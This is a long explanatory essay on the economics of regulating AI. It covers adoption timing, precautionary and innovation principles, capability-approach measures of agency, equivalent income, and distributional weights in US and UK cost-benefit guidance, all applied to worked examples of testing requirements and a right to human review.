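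Over time, the new technology pulls ahead, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 years without one, the 20% probability has fallen to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should have switched after about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the switch takes almost 60 years. This is the paper's most surprising result. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential loss grows faster too. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. But by the paper's formula, only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer when growth is fast. The safest should switch after about 9 years if growth is fast and 18 if it is slow.

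The planner in the model is cautious because waiting brings information and some damage is permanent, not because it dislikes risk. It cares only about average outcomes. Companies that bear only part of the damage will switch to the new technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on the companies' choices by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, though it needs some idea of which sectors those are.

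The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. An important weakness of the model is that it assumes people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion depends on this assumption. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, there is generally a stronger case for faster adoption, because keeping AI off the market also keeps people from discovering its harms.

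Each assumption is true of some harms. Even before a model is released, people can worry that it might help someone make a pathogen, but it is hard to find out how chatbots affect lonely teenagers until teenagers use them. A commentary published by Project Syndicate recommends small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage. That seems sensible for harms that grow with the number of users, but much less so for a catastrophe that one copy of a model could cause.

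Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out rules on how people use the technology. They acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if such rules can prevent misuse.

### Precaution and its opposite

People often summarise the precautionary principle as "better safe than sorry", but it has more than 20 definitions. Kaivanto picks out three of increasing strictness:

| Version | What it requires | Burden of proof |
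|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | Someone should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect | On whoever proposes the activity |
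| Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) | Governments should prevent an activity that carries a risk of significant damage until science shows that the damage will not occur | On whoever proposes the activity, to the point of certainty |

Under weak precaution, a minister can't reject option B just because the 1% estimate is uncertain, but option B still has to be worth its cost. Under strong precaution, developers would have to show that their models are safe. The super-strong version would probably stop them from releasing any powerful new model, since nobody can prove that a catastrophe won't happen.

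A related rule, *maximin*, ignores probabilities. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule handles the invented decision badly, although it sounds cautious. The worst outcome under options A and B is a million deaths plus the cost of the measure, while the worst outcome under no action is a million deaths at no cost. A decision-maker following maximin would therefore do nothing, because the rule doesn't count making a catastrophe less likely as a benefit.

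Maximin favours a safety measure only if it rules out the worst outcome completely, as a perfectly effective ban on dangerous models might. Even then, the answer depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, the worst outcome under a ban could be just as bad.

Industry groups in Europe have promoted an *innovation principle* since 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. Its weak form requires regulators to assess fully how a proposal would affect innovation, while its strongest form reverses the burden of proof. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

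Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator with imperfect evidence can make two mistakes, stopping a harmless technology or allowing a harmful one. The right policy depends on the ratio

(chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly stopping it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)

If the ratio is close to zero, the regulator should intervene at once, because it is unlikely to get evidence that would change the decision. If the ratio is very large, it should allow the technology at once. For ratios in between, it should wait and monitor. Weak precaution and the weak innovation principle are opposite ends of the same rule, and both require the regulator to consider the costs of both mistakes.

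In the example where the risk is either 2% or zero, requiring tests unnecessarily costs $2 billion a year, and failing to require them when they are needed costs $3.68 billion. The two risk levels are equally likely, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 3.68 = 0.54. If evidence can distinguish the two cases reasonably well, the regulator should wait and monitor. If evidence is useless, the middle range disappears and the regulator should require the tests, because the ratio is below one. Kaivanto adds that people who don't trust the scientists treat the evidence as useless. Each group then acts on its own view of the costs, and the groups disagree more.

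The argument works, but mostly because Kaivanto sets aside what people disagree about. The weak principles don't specify who has to prove what, and advocates of the strong ones often refuse to trade off safety or freedom against anything else. Kaivanto also concedes that the method works poorly for general-purpose models. These models have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the loss from wrongly stopping or allowing one.

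### A legal duty, and the problem of tiny probabilities

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They reason that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, these obligations would require states to act before scientists agree on the probability of extinction.

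Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle legally requires. Even if they are right that governments have a duty to do something about the risk, that duty doesn't tell a government which option to choose. According to Winter and Bullock, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes a version of precaution that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. That comparison raises the original problem again, because the probabilities are unknown.

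Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". Suppose an AI catastrophe could kill all 100 million people in a country. At $14.2 million each, their lives are worth $1.42 quadrillion, so a measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million is worth $1.42 billion. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million effect from no effect, so a non-zero risk could justify almost any measure.

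In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel calls this *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation, warns that a straightforward cost-benefit analysis can lead a government to spend vast sums on "phantom risks". He accepts strict rules when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. Otherwise he wants regulators to show evidence that the problem exists and that their solution would work.

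His warning is sound, but it doesn't apply to every argument about catastrophe. Option B has to cut the risk by 1 in 710, which is far more than one in a million. The risk in Jones's simulations averaged 1%. Someone can reasonably think these figures are too high, but the arguments don't depend on tiny probabilities.

Broughel's demand for evidence of the problem is also too strict if it means waiting for a catastrophe to happen, but his demand for evidence that the solution works is harder to dismiss. A government that accepts a one-in-a-million chance that testing saves everyone should also consider a one-in-a-million chance that testing delays a model that would have saved everyone. With no evidence about either, it can't tell whether testing does more good than harm.

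### What someone still has to value

None of these methods removes the need for value judgements:

| Method | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | What preventing a death is worth, and whether any other benefits count |
| Real options | How bad each mistake would be, and what a year's delay costs |
| Weak precaution and the weak innovation principle | The cost of wrongly stopping a technology and of wrongly allowing it |
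| Strong precaution | Which threats are serious enough, and what counts as proof of safety |
| Maximin | Which of the worst outcomes is the least bad |

Maximin only requires the analyst to rank outcomes, not price them, but ranking can be just as hard. A government, for example, might have to decide whether a million deaths would be worse than everyone living permanently under a dictatorship that AI keeps in power.

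Better forecasts of AI won't settle whether the right to human review in option C, which lets people challenge a computer's decision, is worth the $100 a year per person that it costs. The effect of testing is different, because experts might one day learn whether it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 14%.

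## Measuring effects on agency and capability

The value of a statistical life does not help in judging option C's $3 billion right to human review, which prevents no deaths. The *capability approach*, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in 1979, fits gains of this kind better. Under this approach, how well off people are depends on what they are really able to do and be, and what they own and how satisfied they feel are only partial evidence of that.

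### Resources and real opportunities

People use resources, such as money, goods and public services, to achieve *functionings*, which are things they do or are, like holding a job or being healthy. How well someone can turn a resource into a functioning depends on *conversion factors*. A bicycle gives little mobility to a person who never learned to ride, to a woman whose society forbids women to cycle, or to anyone who lives where the roads are terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) classes these obstacles as personal, social and environmental.

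A person's *capability* is the set of functionings really open to them, including those they don't choose. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the option to eat more.

Combinations of opportunities matter as well as each opportunity separately. A poor single parent might be able to take a job with long hours or look after the children properly, but not both. An analyst who checked the two opportunities one at a time would miss this. Counting options doesn't work either. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly any capability, while wiping out malaria adds a lot of capability even though it removes the "option" of living with malaria.

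Legal rights need the same scrutiny, because people with the same right can differ in their capability to use it. A citizen may have the right to vote but live 200 kilometres from the polling station without a car. Under option C, all 30 million people have the right to a human review, but some may not know that a computer made the decision, some may be unable to write an appeal, and some may get the answer after the flat has gone to another tenant.

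### Equal income and equal satisfaction

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) gives the example of two men, Jack and Shiva, who have the same income and are both at home drinking coffee. Their present situations are equally good. Both would like to see a film at a cinema a mile away, but Shiva is disabled and can get there only at substantial cost, if at all.

In Parikh's notation, *v* is the value of a person's present situation and *V* is the value of the best situation they can reach by using their capabilities. Suppose the evening at home is worth 10 to each man. The film is worth 15 to Jack, but only 11 to Shiva after paying for a taxi. Then *v* is 10 for both, while *V* is 15 for Jack and 11 for Shiva. If the city runs an accessible bus that raises Shiva's *V* to 14, the bus is worth 3 to him and nothing to Jack.

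This explains why income and satisfaction aren't enough, but it leaves out part of what Sen wanted. *V* depends only on the best option, so taking away a fasting person's food wouldn't lower it, since they weren't going to eat the food.

The same gap matters for option C. Suppose software approves two people's loans. Both are pleased and have the same income, but only one could have challenged a refusal. A comparison of the two outcomes would leave out whatever that protection is worth.

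Two people can also be equally satisfied because one of them has stopped expecting much. Sen wrote that deprivations can be "suppressed and muffled" when people come to terms with a life they can't change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of people who are very sick but sincerely report that their health is fine. Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to hardship in this way *adaptive preferences*.

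### Agency and minimum levels

Sen treats agency separately from well-being. Someone who gives up a promising career to fight for justice in dangerous places exercises agency by pursuing a goal of their own, even if their well-being falls because they end up poorer and less safe.

Technology could also make people better off while reducing their agency. Suppose a hospital's software picked better treatments than patients would pick for themselves, and patients could neither refuse them nor ask why. They would be healthier but have less say over their own lives. An analyst who measured only health would record only the gain. To count the loss, the analyst has to include agency as a separate criterion.

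The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned Sen's approach into a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She wants every government to guarantee every citizen a minimum of each, and she doesn't accept that more of one can make up for too little of another. The right to contest a computer's decision probably belongs under practical reason or control over one's environment.

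Nussbaum wants the details settled locally, so an analyst has no number for the minimum threshold. Ratti and Graves (2025) remark in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that it isn't clear where the threshold lies.

### Counting shortfalls

One way to measure capability is to set a minimum for each item and count how many minimums a person misses. Alkire and Foster (2016), in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, developed the best-known version, which uses one cut-off to determine whether someone falls short on an item and another to determine how many shortfalls make them poor overall.

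*Technical introduction to the AF Method*, from the University of Oxford research centre OPHI, demonstrates the method on four people and six indicators. The invented example below is the same size and describes people facing automated decisions before option C takes effect. Each "no" is a shortfall.

| | Knows a computer decided | Can learn the reasons | Can get a human review | Can put a case in writing | Can get advice | Can apply elsewhere | Shortfalls |
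|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Tenant | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Borrower | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Benefit claimant | No | No | No | No | No | No | 6 |

Suppose four shortfalls or more count as poor. The calculation then has three steps:

- The headcount is the share of people who are poor, which is 2 ÷ 4 = 1/2.
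- The intensity is the average share of indicators on which the poor fall short, which is (4/6 + 6/6) ÷ 2 = 5/6.
- The adjusted headcount is the product, 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/12, or about 0.42.

The multiplication is there because the headcount alone wouldn't change if the borrower lost something else. The adjusted headcount would rise.

Now the government passes option C. The job applicant, the tenant and the borrower can all get a human review. The claimant has the same legal right but doesn't know that a computer made the decision and couldn't write the appeal, so the bottom row doesn't change. The borrower drops to three shortfalls and no longer counts as poor. The headcount is now 1/4 and the intensity is 1, so the adjusted headcount is 0.25, 40% lower than before.

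That figure depends heavily on the second cut-off. If three shortfalls are enough to count as poor, the borrower stays poor, and the adjusted headcount falls by only 10%, from 0.42 to 0.375. OPHI suggests calculating the measure for several cut-offs, which seems essential here.

At either cut-off, the method does not count the gains to the job applicant and the tenant, because neither was poor to begin with. It is therefore not a good guide to whether option C is worth $3 billion, but it is much better at showing whom the option fails. A government that saw this table might spend some of the money telling claimants that a computer had decided their case and helping them reply.

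### Asking people about their options

What people do is almost always easier to observe than what they could have done. Officials could count the reviews that people request under option C, for example, but the count would leave out everyone who could have asked for one and was content not to. If 2% of the people covered request a review each year, that makes 600,000 reviews at $5,000 each, which sounds like terrible value if only the requests are counted.

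Researchers can use surveys to measure effects on agency and capability. A survey might include questions such as "If a computer turned you down, could you get a person to look again?", "Would you know how?" and "How much control do you have over what happens next?" Researchers would score each answer from 0 to 10 and combine the scores into an index.

When every step is necessary, using the lowest score would make more sense than taking the average. A person who knows exactly how to request a review (10) but has no right to one (0) would average 5 on those two questions, even though they can't get a review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about food, without which a person's other capabilities are worth very little.

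People may also be wrong about their options, especially if they have never tried to use them. Researchers could check by submitting test cases and counting how many reach someone with the power to change the decision. This would also catch a company that technically complies by having an employee approve 400 decisions a day without reviewing them.

Large international reports haven't worked out how to include agency in an index. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* examines how AI can enhance or subvert human agency, and includes a global survey. But the programme's Human Development Index, which Sen helped to create, combines only life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The index would not change if a country handed every decision about its citizens to software, as long as those three measures stayed the same.

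### Equivalent income

Economists have another measure, *equivalent income*, that includes health, work and other parts of life but is expressed in money. It is the income that would leave a person exactly as well off as they are now if everything else in their life were at its best level.

Suppose two people each earn $40,000 a year and have the same illness. One would give up $12,000 a year to be in perfect health, and the other would give up $5,000. If nothing else in their lives needs adjusting for, their equivalent incomes are $28,000 and $35,000. The first person is worse off because, by their own priorities, the illness is a greater loss.

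Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, describes the calculation as ordinary income plus or minus amounts of willingness to pay. This makes the measure hard to classify as either cost-benefit analysis or multi-criteria valuation, because it starts from the idea that well-being has many dimensions, as Sen's followers do, and then prices those dimensions as a cost-benefit analyst would.

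For option C, the two approaches can give the same result. Before the law passes, someone who would pay $80 a year for the right to review has an equivalent income $80 below their actual income. Afterwards they have the right, but if each person covered pays an equal share of the cost, they also pay $100 in tax, so their equivalent income falls by $20. Adding up these changes over 30 million people gives the same total as a cost-benefit analysis.

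Equivalent income also shows who is badly off overall to begin with. The answer for option C changes only if the government decides to give more weight to those people's gains.

Estimating people's priorities is difficult. *Does going beyond income make a difference*, which compares income and equivalent income in the European Union from 2007 to 2011, infers these priorities from a statistical model of life satisfaction. For instance, if people in poor health were typically as satisfied as healthy people with 25% less income, then $40,000 with poor health would be equivalent to $30,000 with good health. *Beyond GDP* (Decancq and Schokkaert, 2014) also uses equivalent incomes to measure well-being in Europe, and mentions jobs, social life and personal safety among the things people care about besides money.

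A model like this estimates the typical priorities of a population, not each person's own. It addresses part of Sen's worry about satisfaction, because a cheerful person and a gloomy one who would make the same trade-offs get the same equivalent income. It doesn't help if hardship has changed the trade-offs people would make. Option C would also be hard to value this way. For someone on $40,000, a right worth $100 equals 0.25% of income, and its effect on life satisfaction would probably be too small to detect.

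### What researchers have measured for AI

Most work applying these ideas to AI consists of proposals. Ratti and Graves argue that anyone assessing an AI tool should ask which conversion factors its developers assumed users have. Their main example is a widely used American algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that predicted patients' health risks from how much they had spent on health care. Spending is a usable measure of risk only for people who can get health care. The algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients.

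Ratti and Graves propose an audit in four steps. Developers write down how they built the tool, software flags the passages that involve conversion factors, ethicists or social scientists examine those passages, and everyone then discusses how to change the design. Their example is an imaginary programme that delivers meals to people with diabetes and might wrongly assume everyone has a freezer and a microwave. The audit seems useful for finding problems, but it wouldn't show how large a loss of capability was. Ratti and Graves also don't report carrying one out.

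Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, a report from California Polytechnic State University, go further towards numbers. They propose a "Human Impact Scorecard", on which an organisation picks the capabilities that matter for a particular use of AI and finds a measure for each. One of their examples compares two facial recognition systems for a secure government building:

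| Capability | Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Bodily integrity | Reported feeling of safety | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort over privacy | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

These figures are illustrations, and Jenkins and Nericcio describe the cases as "lightly fictionalized". They leave combining the rows to multi-criteria decision analysis, which they don't cover. Even so, they say that product A harms privacy much more for a "marginal" gain in QALYs. At the US health department's central value per QALY, that gain of 0.4 QALYs is worth about $290,000. Whether this is marginal depends on how many people feel the discomfort and how much it matters to them, which the scorecard doesn't record.

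In *CARE*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people look up information about sexual and reproductive health. The study covered a specialised chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, and Google Search, and had twelve participants aged 18 to 62. The researchers used capabilities from Nussbaum's list to examine whether each tool widened or narrowed what a person could do.

The tone and format of the answers and the way a tool organised its sources each helped some participants and held others back, and people's jobs, gender identities and experience with AI influenced the effect. An average score for accuracy or ease of use would hide these differences. Twelve participants are far too few to estimate how common either effect is, but they are enough to show that the same design can have both.

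In *Deciding How to Respond*, a paper for policymakers, Fourie (2025) criticizes the EU's AI Act for having no mechanism to assess benefits to society alongside risks. He proposes that officials consider two kinds of freedom: freedom as opportunity, which concerns the options a person has, and freedom as capability, which concerns whether they have the means to use them. Officials would set the rules for a discussion, hold it with the people affected and then decide. This deliberative procedure includes no scale for measuring either freedom.

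*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), the most abstract of these works, concerns the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to this theorem, a competitive market with a price for everything that matters reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. In Perrier's version, people's welfare depends on their rights and institutions as well as on what they consume, and AI systems may make choices on someone's behalf while pursuing a slightly different goal. He proves that the theorem still holds if markets or institutions account for all of these factors.

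Perrier divides rights into those that people can buy, those that somebody assigns to them and those that institutions protect. When he tests whether an outcome is efficient, he holds the assigned and protected rights fixed. So if the law protects a right to human review, the theorem can show that a market is efficient given that right, but not whether the law should have created it, which is the decision the government faces with option C.

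### Is the right worth $100 a year?

In money terms, option C beats option B only if people value the right to review at more than its cost of $100 per person per year. If each death prevented is valued at $14.2 million, option C as a whole passes a cost-benefit test once the right is worth $72, but is still worse than B if the right is worth between $72 and $100.

The threshold applies to the average, so it can be met even if most people don't want the right. If one person in ten would pay $1,200 and the others nothing, the average is $120 and option C wins.

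The threshold may be easier to judge per corrected decision. If one covered person in 100 gets a wrong decision reversed each year, each reversal must be worth at least $10,000. That is plausible for a disability benefit or a mortgage, but far too high for a store card. If one person in 20 gets a reversal, the threshold falls to $2,000. Any value people place on being able to object, whatever the result, is an additional benefit.

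An analyst could also survey people's willingness to pay, but the answers might be too low. People who have spent years dealing with unhelpful bureaucracies may no longer expect anyone to listen, and so offer little for the chance to be heard. This would be a case of adapted preferences. Others, like the benefit claimant in the table, would offer nothing because they don't know that software makes decisions about them. A good survey can explain this to the second group, but it can't so easily change the first group's low expectations.

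Willingness to pay also depends on income. Suppose everyone would give up 0.2% of their income for the right, and the people covered earn $30,000 on average, against a national average of $60,000, because automated decisions fall mostly on people who claim benefits or rent cheap flats. They would offer an average of $60 each, and option C would fail. If they had the same priorities but earned the national average, they would offer $120, and it would pass. Analysts can correct for this with distributional weights, which count a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person.

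People answering for themselves may also leave out effects on others. If one rejected applicant requests a review and the reviewer finds that the software misreads foreign diplomas, the developer can fix the fault for thousands of people who never complained. Developers might also be more careful from the start if they expect reviews.

But Parikh stresses that one person's extra capability may harm others, as when a man learns to pick locks. A tenant who wins a review may get a flat that would have gone to another family, and reviews could slow decisions for everybody. Surveys also tend to overstate what people would pay, and respondents may imagine a thorough review when the law would provide a hurried one. A survey figure of $90 is therefore not proof that the true value is above $100, nor is it enough on its own to reject option C.

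### Who writes the list and who sets the weights

Critics of the capability approach often object, with some justification, that its lists of capabilities are arbitrary. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, while the development economist Sabina Alkire lists seven basic dimensions of well-being, including religion and aesthetic experience. Jenkins and Nericcio adapted Nussbaum's list for AI by adding a healthy natural environment, which they thought she had underemphasised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a count of at least 14 methods for choosing what goes on a list.

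Sen refuses to endorse any fixed list of capabilities because he thinks the people concerned should decide through public discussion, but he has never explained in detail how they should do it. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns offers more practical guidance. She wants anyone who draws up a list to make it explicit, explain the method, suit the list to its purpose and include everything important. For policy work, she also wants both an ideal list and a shorter one based on the available data, so that readers can see what was left out because it couldn't be measured.

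Cost-benefit analysts also work from a list of effects, even if they don't call it one. Robeyns recommends drawing up two versions of such a list, first an ideal one and then one limited to what is feasible to measure and act on. If California's privacy agency had published both, readers could have seen more easily how much it left unpriced.

The objection about weights is harder to answer. Someone who refuses to put a price on agency still has to say how much of it is worth how much of something else. In the table of shortfalls, giving each indicator equal weight means that being able to get advice matters as much as being able to get a review. OPHI allows other weights, but somebody has to choose them. *Introduction* (Comim, Anand and Fennell, 2024), the opening chapter of a book on Sen's work, reports the conclusion from research on collective choice that no ideal rule exists for combining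 people's differing priorities.

Nussbaum's minimum levels avoid weights only while a government can afford to meet them all. Suppose further testing were available at option B's average price of $10 million per death prevented. Spending the $3 billion for human review on testing instead would then prevent 300 deaths a year. Both life and control over one's environment are on Nussbaum's list, and she says governments may not trade one for the other, but a government with only $3 billion left would have to. If it chose the right to review, it would accept one more death a year for every 100,000 people who receive that right.

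Sen answers that people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose four groups value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. They all still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

The same reasoning applies to option C. If three groups value the right to review at $120, $250 and $900 a year, they disagree widely but can all support the option because every figure is above $100. If a fourth group values it at $40, the figures fall on both sides of $100, and the government has to weigh that group's reasons against the others'.

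## Weighing who gains and who pays

The 30 million people covered by option C would pay only $60 each for the right to human review, which costs $100 each, because they earn half the average income. If they earned the average, the same share of their income would be $120, and the option would pass. Distributional weights are meant to correct for this difference in income.

### Deriving the weights

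What people offer for something depends on how much better off it would make them and on how much they would miss the money:

offer = gain in welfare ÷ value of one more dollar to that person

The analyst calculates the gain in welfare by multiplying each person's offer by the value of a dollar to that person. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) recommends this correction because a dollar of measured benefit then represents the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it.

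Nobody can observe the value of a dollar directly, so economists assume a curve. In the usual one, which the Washington Center for Equitable Growth also uses, a dollar's value is proportional to 1 ÷ income^ε. The power ε states how fast a dollar loses value as income rises. At zero, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and at one, it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Comparing each person with someone on the average income gives the distributional weight:

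weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^ε

For the people covered by option C, the ratio of incomes is 2. With a power of 1.4, the weight is 2^1.4 = 2.64, and the $60 offer becomes $158. Option C now passes the $100 test, as it would at any power above about 0.74.

At a power of 1, the weighted value is $120, which is what the same people would offer if they earned the average. A power of 1.4 implies that the right matters about a third more to people on half the average income than to average earners. That may be true of people who rent cheap flats and claim benefits, but nobody has measured it. The result comes from the curve and the assumption that everyone offers the same share of income.

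### Who bears the cost

These figures assume that people on average incomes pay for option C. The analyst has to weight costs as well as benefits, so the verdict can change if someone else pays:

| Power | Value of the right | Cost if average earners pay | Cost if the people covered pay | Cost if people on twice the average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.5 | $85 | $100 | $141 | $71 |
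| 1 | $120 | $100 | $200 | $50 |
| 1.3 | $148 | $100 | $246 | $41 |
| 1.4 | $158 | $100 | $264 | $38 |

If the people covered pay for the right themselves, option C fails at every power, because the same weight multiplies both the costs and the benefits. They would pay $100 for something they value at $60.

This could easily happen, because landlords and lenders who have to provide reviews may recover the cost through higher rents and fees. With a power of 1.4, option C passes only if the people covered bear less than about 36% of the cost and average earners bear the rest. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), the Biden administration's guidance to US regulators, told analysts to trace costs past the company that first pays them to its customers, workers and owners. Benefits can shift in the same way. In May 2026 Britain's Department for Transport published research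 on this problem, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*.

Weights also affect option B. If people on half the average income paid its $2 billion cost through higher software prices, the weighted cost would be $5.3 billion, more than the $2.84 billion value of the 200 deaths it would prevent. If people on twice the average income paid instead, the weighted cost would be $0.76 billion.

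The analyst shouldn't also apply income weights to deaths. US agencies use one VSL for everyone in the country, although poorer people would pay less to reduce their risk. By the budget office's reasoning, this already amounts to an income weight. If VSL rises with income to the power of 1.4, someone on half the average income has a VSL of about $5.4 million, and multiplying it by the income weight of 2.64 gives the $14.2 million used for everyone.

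### What governments allow

The 2023 circular allowed weights but didn't require them. An agency could make the weighted result its main estimate if it also published the ordinary one. The Office of Management and Budget recommended a power of 1.4 and used median income where the formula above uses the average. It also pointed out that an ordinary analysis has weights too, since counting every dollar equally gives everyone a weight of one.

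This guidance lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the budget office to revoke the circular and reinstate its 2003 predecessor (Federal Register, 2025). *Why Rescinding Biden's Circular A-4 Was a Victory for Accountability*, Langer's article for the conservative group CPAC, dates the formal rescission to June. The office's director had already replaced the companion guidance on public spending with a 1992 version in April (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

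The choice of weights now matters less in Washington because cost-benefit analysis matters less. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) explain in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the same order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to save at least as much as the new rule costs. They argue that agencies in effect now compare costs with savings instead of benefits with costs. Under such a test, a government that wanted to adopt option B would have to find ten rules whose repeal saved $2 billion a year, and the 200 deaths wouldn't be counted.

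British practice has moved the other way. The 2026 edition of the UK government's *Green Book* uses a power of 1.3 and adjusts incomes for household size. Officials who apply weights must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. For option C, a minister would see $148 next to $60.

The British government isn't consistent about the power, though. Analysts also use it in discounting, because future people will probably be richer and gain less from each extra pound. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes a power of 1.0, while citing studies that found 1.3 and 1.5. Option C passes at all of these values if average earners pay, but an option with a narrower margin might not.

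### The price of a life in 1995

The effect of income on valuation also led to the 1995 outcry over how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) valued human lives. To price deaths from global warming, the panel's economists valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995). They based the figures on what people in each place would pay for safety.

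At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru objected that the work contained errors, the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported. An Indian statement published by the Global Commons Institute, a campaign group, called the method "absurd and discriminatory". Low values for deaths in poor countries also made the damage from climate change look smaller, and critics feared this could give governments an excuse to do nothing, The Independent reported.

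David Pearce, one of the economists, called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". But according to Times Higher Education, the revised summary conceded that valuing all lives equally would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Pearce's figures reflected what people would pay, but governments don't value their own citizens' deaths this way. A regulator who uses the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for poor and rich Americans has rejected the principle that the economists applied between countries.

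The IPCC's next report, in *The Use of Average Damages*, described one remedy, which is to average the values and apply the result everywhere. This treats people equally but doesn't settle how high the value should be. If the analyst averages over the people who would die, the total doesn't change.

### AI risks that cross borders

The same choice arises for an AI catastrophe. Suppose half of the people whose deaths option B prevents live abroad, in poorer countries:

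| How the analyst counts foreign deaths | Value of deaths prevented per year | Option B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $1.42 billion | −$0.58 billion |
| At a fifteenth of the domestic VSL, as in 1995 | $1.51 billion | −$0.49 billion |
| At one average value for everyone | $1.51 billion | −$0.49 billion |
| At the domestic VSL | $2.84 billion | +$0.84 billion |

Option B passes only if the government values each foreign death prevented at $5.8 million or more, about 41% of the domestic VSL. Official guidance mostly supports the first row. The *Green Book* defines social value as value to UK residents. Under the reinstated American circular, agencies should focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2023).

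A government that leaves out foreign deaths should also leave out foreign costs. If foreign shareholders and customers bore 30% of the cost of testing, option B's domestic cost would fall to $1.4 billion, and the option would narrowly pass. The 2023 circular called for this consistency. It also allowed agencies to count effects abroad in their main estimate in some cases, such as when this might persuade other countries to act.

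That exception is important for AI. Suppose two equally rich countries are each considering option B, and each country's tests would prevent 100 deaths at home and 100 in the other country. If each counts only its own citizens, it compares $1.42 billion of benefits with a $2 billion cost and rejects the tests. If both adopt them, each country has 200 fewer deaths among its own citizens for the same $2 billion and comes out $0.84 billion ahead. So even a government that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to count foreign deaths, as long as others are likely to do the same.

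### The case for weights and the case for cash

The argument for weights so far is that a dollar matters more to a poor person. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends a further reason, *prioritarianism*, which holds that a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, even after the analyst has adjusted for a dollar's greater value to the poor.

Suppose people on half the average income have 80% of the average person's welfare, and a unit of welfare counts in inverse proportion to how much welfare a person already has. Each unit they gain then counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much as it would for the average person. Applying this weight on top of the income weight of 2.64 raises the value of the right to review from $158 to $198.

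*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) recommends weights to reflect how much a dollar matters at different incomes, but not to give priority to the worse off. This seems sensible, because economists can look for evidence about the effect of income, but no data could show how much priority the worse off deserve.

Critics reject even the first kind. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, objects that the 2023 guidance turned the analysis of efficiency into a tool for redistribution. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* warns that policymakers will think they are making a scientific decision when the numbers rest on a hidden value judgement. That warning is fair for a weighted total published alone, but an unweighted total also rests on a hidden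 value judgement. Publishing both, as the British do, at least shows how much the result depends on that judgement.

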